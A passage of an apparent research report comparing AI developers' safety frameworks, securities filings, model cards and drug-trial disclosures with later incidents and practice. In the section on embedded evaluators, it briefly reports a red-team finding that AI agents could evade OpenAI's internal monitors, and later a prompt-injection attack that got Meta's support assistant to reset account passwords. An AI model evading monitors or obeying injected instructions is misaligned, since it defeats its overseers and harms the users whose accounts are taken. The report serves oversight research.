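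That also means outsiders would notice if Birch became less careful but miss an equal decline at Aster. Zhu's method detects changes to the text, such as a deleted number, but not a looser reading of an old phrase.

A rough comparison of four companies shows no clear link between a policy's SaferAI score and how many of its commitments the next version weakened, removed or moved. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had the highest score, 34%, and 56 of its 69 commitments were changed in these ways. Meta's framework scored 21% and had 11 of 49 changed, and Microsoft's scored 18% and had 9 of 40 changed. But Naver's scored only 10% and had 11 of 17 changed. The Naver comparison is less reliable because the earlier version is public only as an English summary. Four companies are also too few to settle the matter, and SaferAI's criteria cover much more than precision. To find out whether vague promises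 last longer, a researcher would need to know how companies apply them internally.

Precise promises may serve readers better than vague ones even if developers withdraw them more often, because readers can treat a withdrawal as a warning. Scores would reflect these warnings if raters named the version of the document they scored and scored it again after each revision, as Zhu recommends.

Zhu also argues that the law requires the wrong thing. California requires developers to justify changes to a framework, and the European code calls for a changelog on how and why it changed, but neither obliges a developer to list each weakened commitment. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions that predate SB 53 and 67% in the five that came after it took effect. These revisions are too few to show that the law made things worse, but they give no sign that it helped. A redline would be an easy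 remedy, since software can produce one automatically, although readers would still have to work out which edits matter.

In March 2025 Meta revised its framework but kept the label "version 1.1", so a reader who tracked only version numbers would have missed the change. The new text covered only models that exceed the most capable ones available, and no longer those that match them.

### Compliance with little content

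Developers can also comply with a rule while revealing almost nothing. For example, California's AB 2013 requires summaries of training data. OpenAI posted a short statement that it uses publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted a similarly brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. It said that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's document more detailed than OpenAI's or Google's, but concluded that none of the three was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

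OpenAI's statement is boilerplate, and Google's is nearly as general but a little more candid.

Shen and colleagues attribute such results to three gaps. The *specification gap* is the difference between a law's purpose and what it requires. An author who wants to know whether a developer trained on her novel would need a way to search the training data for it, but AB 2013 requires the developer to say only whether its datasets contain any copyrighted material. Legislators weakened the bill before it passed, changing "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and allowing broad ranges instead of exact quantities.

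The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it and sets no standard format for disclosures. The attorney general can probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, but a private plaintiff would have to show a financial loss caused by the missing disclosure, not by the use of the data. Outsiders also cannot check a developer's summary by questioning the model, because a model may have learned from a book without ever reproducing a passage. Food labels have a similar enforcement problem, even though inspectors can analyse the food. Between 1998 and 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

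The *impact gap* is that even accurate and complete disclosure may change nothing. Most customers could not make sense of a list of thousands of datasets. Those who could might find that every good model had used much the same data, and so have no better product to switch to. Shen and colleagues therefore suggest that disclosure rules should serve journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret the details for others.

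xAI sued California over AB 2013 at the end of December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). The state opposed xAI's request for an injunction, arguing that the law does not require companies to reveal trade secrets (MLex, *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law*). This argument suggests that the short statements from OpenAI and Google are close to what the state expects.

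Safety frameworks can have the same three gaps. SB 53 requires thresholds but does not specify how strict they must be. Officials may struggle to find out whether a developer follows them. A customer who reads that a company has loosened its pledge to pause may find that the company's main competitors have done the same.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders check their practices from inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on October 15 that six people from METR now had access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

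OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Such evaluators could answer questions that Wang and colleagues could not, such as whether a company that publishes nothing about insider threats has a programme to detect them. An earlier exercise at OpenAI suggests what they may find. Two researchers, from METR and from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026, METR reported several ways an agent could avoid the monitors. When the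 testing began, OpenAI did not monitor any of its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, also published in October 2026, OpenAI wrote that it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

The conditions limit what readers can conclude from a favourable report. A redaction may protect a real secret or remove the most damaging fact, and readers cannot tell which unless the evaluator is allowed to say how much is missing. A delay matters because practices change quickly, and METR's October report described OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on July 21. An agreed scope can also leave out the team whose work most needs checking.

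Companies that admit evaluators may also be unusually confident that the evaluators will find few problems, so good reports on Anthropic and OpenAI would be weak evidence about developers that keep evaluators out. But METR now works inside both companies, and it could directly measure how far their documents match their practice by asking both the same questions and comparing the answers with internal records.

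## Company filings matched to later incidents

Researchers can also compare a company's answers with later incidents, without knowing what happens inside the company. Securities filings work well for this because they are dated, public and similar in form. Companies also have some reason to write them carefully, since a false filing can lead to criminal charges, as *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) explains. Researchers first made this comparison for computer security.

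### Security warnings and later breaches

In their 2009 paper on information security, Wang and colleagues searched four American newspapers and two technology news sites for breaches at listed companies between 1997 and 2008. They found 62 companies with a breach on a known date and no other major company news around that date. For each breach, they took anything the company had written about security risks in its last annual report before the breach. For comparison, they took a report from a random year for each of 62 listed companies with no reported breach. Some reports did not mention security, which left 77 passages, 43 from breached companies and 34 from the others.

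Software grouped the passages into four clusters by the words they shared. A decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules, then sorted the clusters into two groups. About 80% of the passages in one group came from companies that later had a breach, and about 75% of those in the other came from companies that did not. Overall, the tree sorted 77% of passages correctly.

Passages in the mostly unbreached group contained more action verbs, such as "implement" and "prevent", while those in the mostly breached group relied on nouns such as "disaster", "failure" and "interruption". This fits the idea that some companies write about precautions they have taken, while others list dangers to protect themselves from lawsuits.

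But action words don't make an answer specific. A company can write that it has "implemented measures to prevent attacks" without naming a single measure. In a later step, Wang and colleagues counted a passage as action-oriented if it contained one of these verbs. This rule can misclassify passages. They reprint Amazon's warning in its annual report for 2000 that viruses and break-ins "could prevent us from providing services", where "prevent" describes the harm rather than a precaution. A search for action verbs would also miss Amazon's admission, in the same passage, that it had no backup systems or formal disaster recovery plan.

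The 77% is also less impressive than it sounds. Of the 62 passages behind it, 35 came from breached companies, so guessing "breach" every time would have been right 56% of the time. The tree got 48 right instead of 35. But Wang and colleagues also used 62 passages to build the tree, so the 77% may come from the cases it was fitted to, where a rule usually does well. In the example they print, they held back 15 other passages. The tree sorted 12 of these correctly, while guessing "breach" every time would have got 8. A tree with no skill would get at least 12 right about one time in 30.

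Even the 15 passages were not a completely fresh test, because Wang and colleagues had clustered all 77 passages together and chosen the number of clusters that gave the fewest errors. They report an average accuracy of about 76% across other random splits, but those splits reused the same 77 passages.

Adding more unbreached companies to bring the sample to 300 raised accuracy to 79%, but that rise may mean little. If the added companies wrote about security as often as the first 62 did, about three quarters of the passages would have come from unbreached companies, and guessing "no breach" every time would have been right about 75% of the time.

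The tree's flags would be wrong much more often for an investor than in the study, because half the companies in the study's sample had been breached and real breaches are rarer. Suppose 20 companies in 1,000 have a reported breach next year. At the study's rates, the tree would flag 16 of those 20 (80%) and about 254 of the other 980 (26%). Only 16 of the 270 flagged companies, or 6%, would have a breach, so an investor who treated every flagged company as unsafe would usually be wrong. The flags might still interest an insurer, because 6% is three times the average risk of 2%.

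Companies that wrote nothing about security tended to have no reported breach. When Wang and colleagues added these companies to the analysis, the companies fell into the mostly unbreached group, and accuracy rose to about 80%. If they had stayed silent to hide bad news, as in Grossman's example of the apple seller, they should have had more breaches. The result fits the lawsuit explanation better, although some companies may have written nothing because they had few computers worth attacking.

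Wang and colleagues counted only breaches that reached the press. An online shop that goes down for a day is likely to make the news and also to warn investors about outages. About 41% of the breached companies were in business services, an industry category that includes software. The results were similar after allowing for industry, but the study could not include breaches that companies kept quiet. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some companies may disclose a lot and invest little in security, while others do the reverse.

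Binkley (2021), in *Can You See It Coming?*, studied filings from 2011 to 2019 and sorted companies into three groups by the tone of their warnings, whether they mentioned cyberattack insurance, the state of their internal controls and their work on social responsibility. Companies that described themselves as vulnerable and mentioned insurance were more likely to be breached later. The other two groups showed no significant link to later breaches.

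Companies that expect an attack may be the ones that buy insurance, in which case the warning is a real sign of danger. Binkley also suggests that hackers may read filings to learn about a company's weaknesses. If they do, a frank warning could lead to the breach it describes.

### When the SEC asked companies to warn

In October 2011 the SEC issued guidance on how companies should disclose cybersecurity risks. *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors* (Li, No and Wang, 2018) compares filings from before and after the guidance. Before it, companies that warned of cybersecurity risks were more likely to report an incident later, but afterwards this link was no longer statistically significant. Li and colleagues conclude that the guidance may have encouraged companies to include a warning whatever their level of risk. The length of a warning was still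 related to later incidents.

Suppose, for example, that 100 exposed companies each have a 10% chance of a breach and 900 sheltered ones each have a 1% chance. If only the exposed companies warn of breaches, a company with a warning is ten times as likely to have one as a company without. If the regulator then asks for warnings and 800 of the sheltered companies add one, the 900 companies with warnings can expect 18 breaches (2%) and the remaining 100 can expect one (1%). Companies with warnings are now only twice as likely to have a breach as those without, although no company's own risk has changed. A researcher would struggle to detect that difference with only 100 companies in the group without warnings.

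By 2018, more than 90% of companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large American companies, warned of cyber risk in their filings, according to Audit Analytics' *Nearly 70% of affected public companies did not report cybersecurity breaches*. But listed companies disclosed only 29 of the 84 breaches they suffered in 2017 in those filings.

The SEC replaced guidance with binding rules in 2023. Companies must now report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. Their annual reports must also describe how they manage cyber risk, how the board oversees it and what expertise the responsible managers have. California now asks AI developers similar governance questions.

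Haapamäki and Sihvonen, in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (2026), analysed the first 3,440 sets of answers, which companies filed in 2024. Larger companies and those with particular kinds of auditor wrote differently, and companies' answers tended to resemble those of their peers. Neither a company's past cyber incidents nor known weaknesses in its computer systems helped explain how long, repetitive or specific its answers were. In earlier research on voluntary disclosure, companies that had suffered a breach tended to write more.

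Haapamäki and Sihvonen did not test whether the new answers predict later breaches. But companies with a history of breaches wrote no less specifically than others, which one would not expect if specific answers came mainly from companies with good security. Four industry experts who read sample answers told the researchers that companies wrote them to comply rather than to inform. The experts also thought the rule had helped companies document their security and hold managers to account. If so, it may have improved practice without making the answers better predictors. Haapamäki and Sihvonen add that some of the vagueness may be prudent, since details could help attackers.

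### AI incidents and the warnings before them

In November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues carried out the largest comparison of this kind for AI. They started with the 9,001 incidents they had merged from the three public databases and found 328 companies that file with the SEC and had provided or used the AI systems involved. They collected 18,229 of these companies' filings from January 2015 to September 2026. For 1,901 incidents, a company had filed an annual report before the incident and another annual or quarterly report after it. The researchers have released the matches as the Disclosure–Incident Securities Corpus.

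A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, labeled each incident with one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities, and used the same types to label passages about AI in the companies' risk sections. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, its labels agreed closely with a human coder's (kappas of 0.92 and 0.89). An incident counted as previously disclosed if the company's latest annual report, or a quarterly report since then, had already mentioned that type of risk.

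Two incidents at Alphabet in November 2024 show how the matching works. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had already warned in its filings that its AI might produce harmful content, and it repeated the warning in its next filing. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet did not mention this kind of risk in its filings before or after the incident.

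| | Risk type disclosed afterwards | Not disclosed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed beforehand** | 845 | 7 |
| **Not disclosed beforehand** | 99 | 950 |

Of the 1,901 incidents, 1,049 involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed beforehand. In only 99 of these did the company disclose that type of risk afterward, either in its next filing or in a separate report on the incident. The other 950, half of all incidents, involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before nor after.

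Companies' disclosures covered some kinds of harm far better than others. Companies disclosed the risk type of 67% of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors, breaks down or fails under attack. They disclosed it for only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information and the concentration of power. None of the 65 incidents that damaged the information supply had a matching disclosure.

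The law explains much of this difference. Companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, but harm to the public may cost the company nothing. Someone injured by a driverless car can sue its maker, but a country whose news sites lose their readers usually can't sue. Among disclosed incidents involving the safety or limitations of AI systems, the matching passages often described harm only to the company (245 of 383), through lawsuits, fines or lost sales.

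This supports part of the lawsuit explanation, which predicts that companies will warn about harms they might have to pay for. Fraud also fits, though less well. American law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post, and companies did not disclose the relevant type of risk for 42% of fraud incidents. Company size also matters. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple before 12 of its 72, perhaps because no single failure would be large enough to worry their investors.

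### Whether the pattern is an accident

A company that warns of many risks will cover some incidents by chance. Large American companies have written an average of 13 pages about risks in recent years, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, so many matches could occur by chance. To test for this, Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the risk types among the companies' incidents from the same year, then checked again whether each company had disclosed the risk types now assigned to its incidents. They repeated this 1,000 times.

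For example, suppose a company had three chatbot errors and one case of disinformation in a year, and had warned only about errors. With the real labels, its warnings would cover the three errors but not the disinformation. After the labels were shuffled, the disinformation case would be labeled "error", and so count as covered, 75% of the time. If the real results resembled the shuffled ones, the kind of harm would not matter.

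Shuffling the labels within each company and year gave prior disclosure rates of 54% for system failures and 29% for social system harms. The real rates were 62% and 1%. The 25-percentage-point gap in the shuffled data reflects which companies and years had which incidents, but the real gap was 61 points. The overall share of previously disclosed incidents stayed at 45%, but this isn't evidence either way, because this kind of shuffling can hardly change the total.

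The gap between the two kinds of harm was still 52 points within the 13 companies that had both, so differences between companies cannot account for most of it.

The figure for social system harms depends on how finely researchers divide the risks. When Allmendinger and colleagues used seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the share of these harms that companies never disclosed fell from 98% to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then counted as a warning about harm to the information supply. The share for all incidents fell only from 50% to 42%. It fell to 26% when they counted a warning about any AI harm.

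### Tesla, Meta and the limits of coverage

Tesla had previously disclosed the risk type of 93% of its incidents, compared with 44% at Alphabet and 41% at Meta. Tesla's higher rate does not mean that its cars are safer than Meta's social networks. Most of Tesla's incidents involve one kind of product, and the company has for years warned investors about accidents with its driver-assistance features. Meta's incidents range from scam advertisements to chatbots, so it had more types of risk to disclose.

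Tesla's warnings were also more candid than most. In February 2021 it wrote that its vehicles "have been involved" in accidents and that it expected more. Alphabet, by contrast, warned that its AI efforts "may give rise to risks related to harmful content, inaccuracies". Under the study's rules, either sentence can count as covering an incident.

The study can count a generic warning as fully covering an incident, so it doesn't measure specificity. For example, Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" was enough to cover a case in which its Bing chatbot made things up. To check their matches, Allmendinger and colleagues used two language models to compare 94 incidents with the passages that supposedly covered them. One model classified the passage as describing the harm for the same kind of system in 46 cases, describing it only in general terms in 43, and not matching the incident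 in five.

The study is also limited to companies that had at least one incident. It has no comparison group like the 62 unbreached companies that Wang and colleagues used. Suppose one of the 328 companies warned about 9 of its 10 incidents and another warned about neither of its 2. The first has better coverage and more incidents, but it is impossible to tell which is safer without knowing how many people used each company's products. Because the study excludes companies that issued the same warnings but had no incidents, it doesn't show whether companies that disclose more have fewer incidents, more or the same number.

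The matched sample excludes OpenAI, Anthropic, TikTok and X because they were not SEC registrants in the study's data. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC, and five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) accounted for 76% of the rest. The results are therefore mainly about a few very large companies, most of which make their money from something other than selling AI models.

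### The rush to warn after ChatGPT

AI warnings have followed a similar course to cyber warnings, although the SEC issued no new guidance on AI. The share of companies in the study that disclosed any harm from AI rose from 13% at the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 57% by the third quarter of 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, and more than a quarter came in the first three months of 2024.

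Only 6% of the new disclosures followed an incident of the same type at the same company in the previous year, so few companies were reacting to their own experience. Tesla and Microsoft had described several of these risks years earlier. Other companies started disclosing them at about the same time as each other, once AI was in the news, rather than gradually copying Tesla and Microsoft.

As a result, the share of incidents whose risk type the company had never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The share fell most for incidents involving discrimination and toxic content that affected groups or society, from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. But experience with cybersecurity warnings suggests that warnings become less informative as they become more common. Investors learned something about Tesla from its 2016 warning of driver-assistance failures, but they learn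 much less about any one company when more than half of the companies warn of AI harms.

### What companies write after an incident

If some companies are candid, their filings should show it after an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues examined the 845 incidents for which the company had disclosed that type of risk both before and after the incident. In 45% of these cases, the company left the relevant passage unchanged, and in another 44% it changed the text without adding anything about that type of risk. Of all the incidents in the study, only 23 (about 1%) led to a revision that referred to the technology, product, feature or harm involved, and companies reported the incident itself in 33 (1.7%).

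A company's revised filing can omit an incident of a kind it had already warned about, as a case at Meta shows. In January 2026, Meta warned investors about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". That April, hackers got its AI support assistant to reset Instagram passwords and took over accounts, including one from the Obama White House. The researchers classed Meta's next revision, which did not disclose the attack, as unspecific.

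Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, reached a similar result by a different method. They took 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved 21 listed American companies, and searched each company's filings from the following 12 months. Before calculating the results, they registered how they would classify what they found.

| Strongest disclosure within a year | Incidents | Share |
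|---|---|---|
| Identified the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Mentioned only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Mentioned the same kind of technology or harm in general | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. Just 84 of the 278 incidents matched a passage on both the technology and the harm. For example, a company whose chatbot gave dangerous advice might have mentioned chatbots only in connection with copyright.

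Companies mostly disclosed incidents that had already affected their accounts or gone to court. Zillow, a property website, reported about $304 million in charges when it closed a business that bought and sold homes using an algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring of Cruise, its driverless-car company. No company disclosed any of the 57 incidents in which generative AI made errors, or any of the 70 that involved misinformation or harmful content.

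Severity made no detectable difference to whether companies disclosed an incident. They disclosed 2 of 42 severe incidents and 4 of 215 limited ones, counting those that appeared only through a legal consequence. With seven disclosures in all, the study could easily have missed a real effect. To check their searches, Chincholikar and Chawla also read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the other incidents and found no further disclosures. Their results agree well with those of Allmendinger and colleagues, but the two studies are not independent because they share a database and many of the same large companies.

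Neither study shows that the companies broke the law. Filings are not meant to list every incident, and most of these events may have been too small to matter to investors. But a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. Yahoo's successor company paid $35 million in 2018 to settle SEC charges of this kind over a data breach, and Facebook agreed to pay $100 million in 2019 over the misuse of its users' data.

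If almost every company leaves 98% of incidents out of its filings, a candour score based on those filings would barely distinguish one company from another. The few high scores would mostly go to companies whose failures were too expensive to leave out.

### Share prices after an incident

Some studies use share prices to judge whether a disclosure was useful. Allmendinger and colleagues report that Tianqi Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have allowed for the risk in advance, companies may tend to disclose risks whose incidents are less costly, or investors may expect earlier warnings to protect the company in court.

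Wang and colleagues had found the opposite for security breaches. In a sample of 88, shares did about 5 percentage points worse over the three days around the news of a breach if the company had disclosed a matching risk. Shares also fell about 4 points more if the company's warnings contained no action words, but this result came from only 26 cases and did not hold up when the researchers allowed for companies choosing their disclosures strategically.

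Earlier warnings may have reassured investors about AI incidents and alarmed them about breaches, or the small breach sample may have produced a misleading result. Either way, a share price reflects what investors expect an incident to cost the company, so it would hardly move if a chatbot harmed many people who could not sue.

Share-price volatility can also rise for reasons unrelated to safety. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) describes research in which companies that discussed AI in their filings later had more volatile share prices. They also increased sales and employment faster and spent more on research. These are signs of a company expanding into a new business, which makes its future harder to predict whether or not its products hurt anyone.

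### Model cards and recorded harms

Model cards are closer than securities filings to the documents that AI raters score. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share AI models. Only 64,116 cards, or 14%, had a section on risks. About 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the website's template unfilled.

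The remaining 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of a risk. Rao and colleagues compared these with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, using a language model to sort both into the same categories.

| Kind of risk or harm | Share of developers' mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and limitations of the system | 37% | 24% |
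| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

The filings and the later incidents differ most on malicious use, such as scams with deepfake videos. Developers wrote mostly about problems they could see when testing a model, while many of the recorded harms came from how other people used it.

Some of the developers' warnings were specific. One was about a model's "biases toward anime female characters", and another was about trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words. Others were as vague as "makes mistakes". The developer of a video model listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces" but did not mention what a fraudster could do with them. A rater who rewarded specificity would give the anime warning high marks, although it concerns a much smaller harm than fraud.

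The table doesn't show that developers misjudged their own models, because someone who shares a tool for sorting product reviews has no reason to warn about deepfakes. Many cards are copies, and Rao and colleagues counted a warning each time it appeared, so a single popular card could contribute thousands of mentions. The mix of incidents also depends on the source. In Allmendinger and colleagues' larger collection, malicious use made up 43% of incidents, about twice the share in the table.

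Rao and colleagues compared totals rather than matching each developer's warnings to its own incidents, so they could not test whether developers with better cards cause less harm. That test would be hardest for malicious use, because scammers rarely reveal which model they used. Allmendinger and colleagues found no named provider or user of the AI system in 1,706 of their 3,828 malicious-use incidents.

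## Evidence from drug trials and hospitals

In medicine, researchers can often compare an organisation's answers with a record that someone else keeps. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds the trial plans that drug companies made before anyone knew the results. In England, officials count hospital deaths whether or not staff report an incident.

### What drug makers declare in advance

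The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 covers many trials of drugs and medical devices. The sponsor, usually the company, university or agency that starts the trial, must enter it in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first person. The sponsor must also submit a summary of the results within 12 months of the trial's completion, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Should Get Far More Aggressive About Clinical Trial Reporting, Study Says*. The law exempts phase 1 trials, which are small early tests in people.

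The registry entry names a primary outcome, the measurement researchers will use to judge whether the treatment worked. Suppose a company registers "average change in depression score after eight weeks on 40 mg a day". The drug fails on that measure but seems to reduce anxiety after four weeks, so the company publishes an article about anxiety. Anyone who compares the article with the registry can see the switch. If the company had registered "improvement in symptoms", either measure would have matched the entry.

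Switching outcomes can make a useless drug look effective. When a company tests such a drug, each outcome it measures has a 2.5% chance of favouring the drug by enough to count as statistically significant. If it measures ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%.

Registration also makes a company's silence more informative. Once a company registers a trial, everyone knows when the results are due, so it can't hide bad results by acting as if it had nothing to report.

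### What the FDA knew about antidepressants

Before the FDA approves a drug, the company must submit the results of all its phase 2 and phase 3 trials, the larger tests of whether the drug works. The FDA also receives the plans for these trials before they start. Its files therefore include failed trials. In 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner used the files to check what companies had told doctors about 12 antidepressants. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants.

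The researchers counted a trial as faithfully reported if a journal article agreed with the FDA's verdict on the primary outcome. They also calculated the effect size for each group of drugs, which is the difference in improvement between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, measured in standard deviations.

| | Older drugs (approved 1987–2002) | Newer drugs (approved 2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
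| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Negative trials faithfully reported | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Effect size in FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Companies reported nearly all the positive trials in both periods. As a result, the journals made the older drugs look about a third more effective than they were, and the newer ones about a fifth. The exaggeration for the newer drugs disappears if the analysis includes only doses the FDA clearly approved. But the FDA approves doses that succeeded in trials, so that analysis leaves out many of the results a company would most want to hide.

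The eight newer trials that companies failed to report faithfully all involved two drugs. One was vilazodone, which the FDA judged to have succeeded in two trials and failed in five. The company published only the two successful trials.

The maker of the other drug, desvenlafaxine, left one failed trial unpublished and combined two others in a single article. The article used a different statistical method for patients who had dropped out, which produced the significant result given in the abstract. The two trials' separate results, neither significant, began on the fifth page of the results section. Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the original method and found an effect size of 0.10, which could easily have been due to chance.

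The desvenlafaxine article contained many exact figures and would have scored highly for specificity, but those figures misled readers who did not know the original plan. Turner and colleagues could see what had changed because the FDA had kept that plan.

The public registry would have helped less. Turner and colleagues list no registry number for any of the six unpublished trials, compared with 2 of the 24 published ones. Some of these trials probably began before medical journals required registration for publication, a policy their editors announced in 2004.

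Journal articles can overstate a drug's effect even when its maker publishes every trial. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reanalyses the 2008 data, notes that the makers of fluoxetine (Prozac) published all its trials. The drug's effect was still 10% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals, because articles can leave out or change particular analyses.

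Turner and colleagues think registration and reporting laws probably played a major part in the improvement since 2008, but they add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of it anyway. With only four newer drugs and no comparison group, they can't separate these causes. Their study is also about whether drugs worked, and a company that reports benefits faithfully may not report side effects equally well. In earlier research on the older drugs, they found that articles' accounts of serious side effects were often incomplete or inconsistent with the FDA's.

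### A deadline with almost no enforcement

For the law's first ten years, people disagreed about which trials it covered, so nobody could measure compliance reliably. A rule that took effect in 2017 defined coverage in terms that software could apply. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole registry in September 2019 and found 4,209 trials with results due. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of them (41%), late for 964, and not at all for 1,523 (36%).

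After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that the largest sponsors' odds of reporting on time were about 12 times those of the smallest. Companies' odds were about three times those of universities and other sponsors outside industry and government. US government agencies did worst, reporting 31% of their trials on time. Punctuality seems to depend heavily on experience and on having staff to do the paperwork, which may have little to do with whether the treatment is safe. But companies' overdue trials were more likely than other sponsors' to stay unreported, perhaps because companies miss fewer deadlines by accident and more on purpose.

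The FDA could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each late trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that it could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record of any fines. The maximum has since risen with inflation to $14,724 a day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* that in April 2026 the FDA's website still showed no fines from the previous five years.

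Even a warning letter can get sponsors to report missing trial results. *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) examined 58 preliminary warnings that the FDA had sent since 2013, nearly all about missing results. About 90% of the recipients promptly supplied what was missing, according to FDAnews' *Study Says FDA Should Step Up Trial Reporting Enforcement*. CenterWatch reports a median delay of three weeks after a warning. The FDA chose whom to warn, so other sponsors might respond less readily, but results that arrive within three weeks of a letter could probably have arrived sooner.

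The FDA has sent few such letters, and it rarely follows them with a formal notice of noncompliance. In July 2026, the FDA's list of formal notices on *ClinicalTrials.gov* had eight entries, the earliest from April 2021. After campaigners petitioned it, the FDA agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It estimated that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law still had no results in the registry (FDA, 2026). That is lower than the 2019 figure of 36%, but the two counts used different methods. In October, the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

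A legal duty to report results may increase reporting even when nobody is fined. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found registry results for 46% of 1,091 university trials, and cites a rate of 77% for trials covered by the law or a similar federal policy. The two groups differ in other ways, including who sponsors them, so the law may explain only part of the gap.

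The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Two lawyers who advise sponsors told Al-Faruque that many sponsors don't know they have to report results or forget the deadline. The registry can't show how often either explanation applies, because it shows only that a result is missing, not what it was. Turner and colleagues needed results held by the FDA to show that the missing antidepressant trials were failures.

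### Scoring drug companies for openness

The Good Pharma Scorecard is the drug industry's nearest equivalent to the transparency indexes for AI. Bioethics International, a nonprofit, first published it in 2015 and scored 15 drugs for which ten large companies had won FDA approval in 2012. The companies had disclosed only about two-thirds of the trials behind each drug, according to Bioethics International's *Clinical Trial Results Disclosure by Large Biopharmaceutical Companies* (2015).

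According to a summary from Stanford Law School, the 2017 edition covered 19 drugs approved in 2014, which 11 companies had tested in 553 trials. Companies earned marks for registering trials, reporting results, sharing synopses of their full study reports and publishing journal articles. Johnson & Johnson and Sanofi both scored 100%, according to Bioethics International (2017). The 2019 edition added a measure of how well companies share trial data with other researchers.

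These marks are more reliable than most of those in the AI indexes because raters can check them against a list of trials. If a company ran 50 trials and reported 40, a rater can name the 10 that are missing. The Foundation Model Transparency Index can record that a developer published some risk tests, but it has no list of all the tests the developer ran.

A perfect score on the scorecard means that a company disclosed its trials, but it doesn't directly measure how safe the company's drugs are. To test for a connection, a researcher could compare companies' scores with their drugs' safety warnings and withdrawals over the following decade. With only 11 companies, though, the correlation would have to be about 0.6 or stronger to pass the usual test of significance, and the two companies at 100% would have identical scores. A company that runs thorough trials and reports all of them might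 also receive more warnings because regulators would know of more side effects.

### Do safer hospitals report more?

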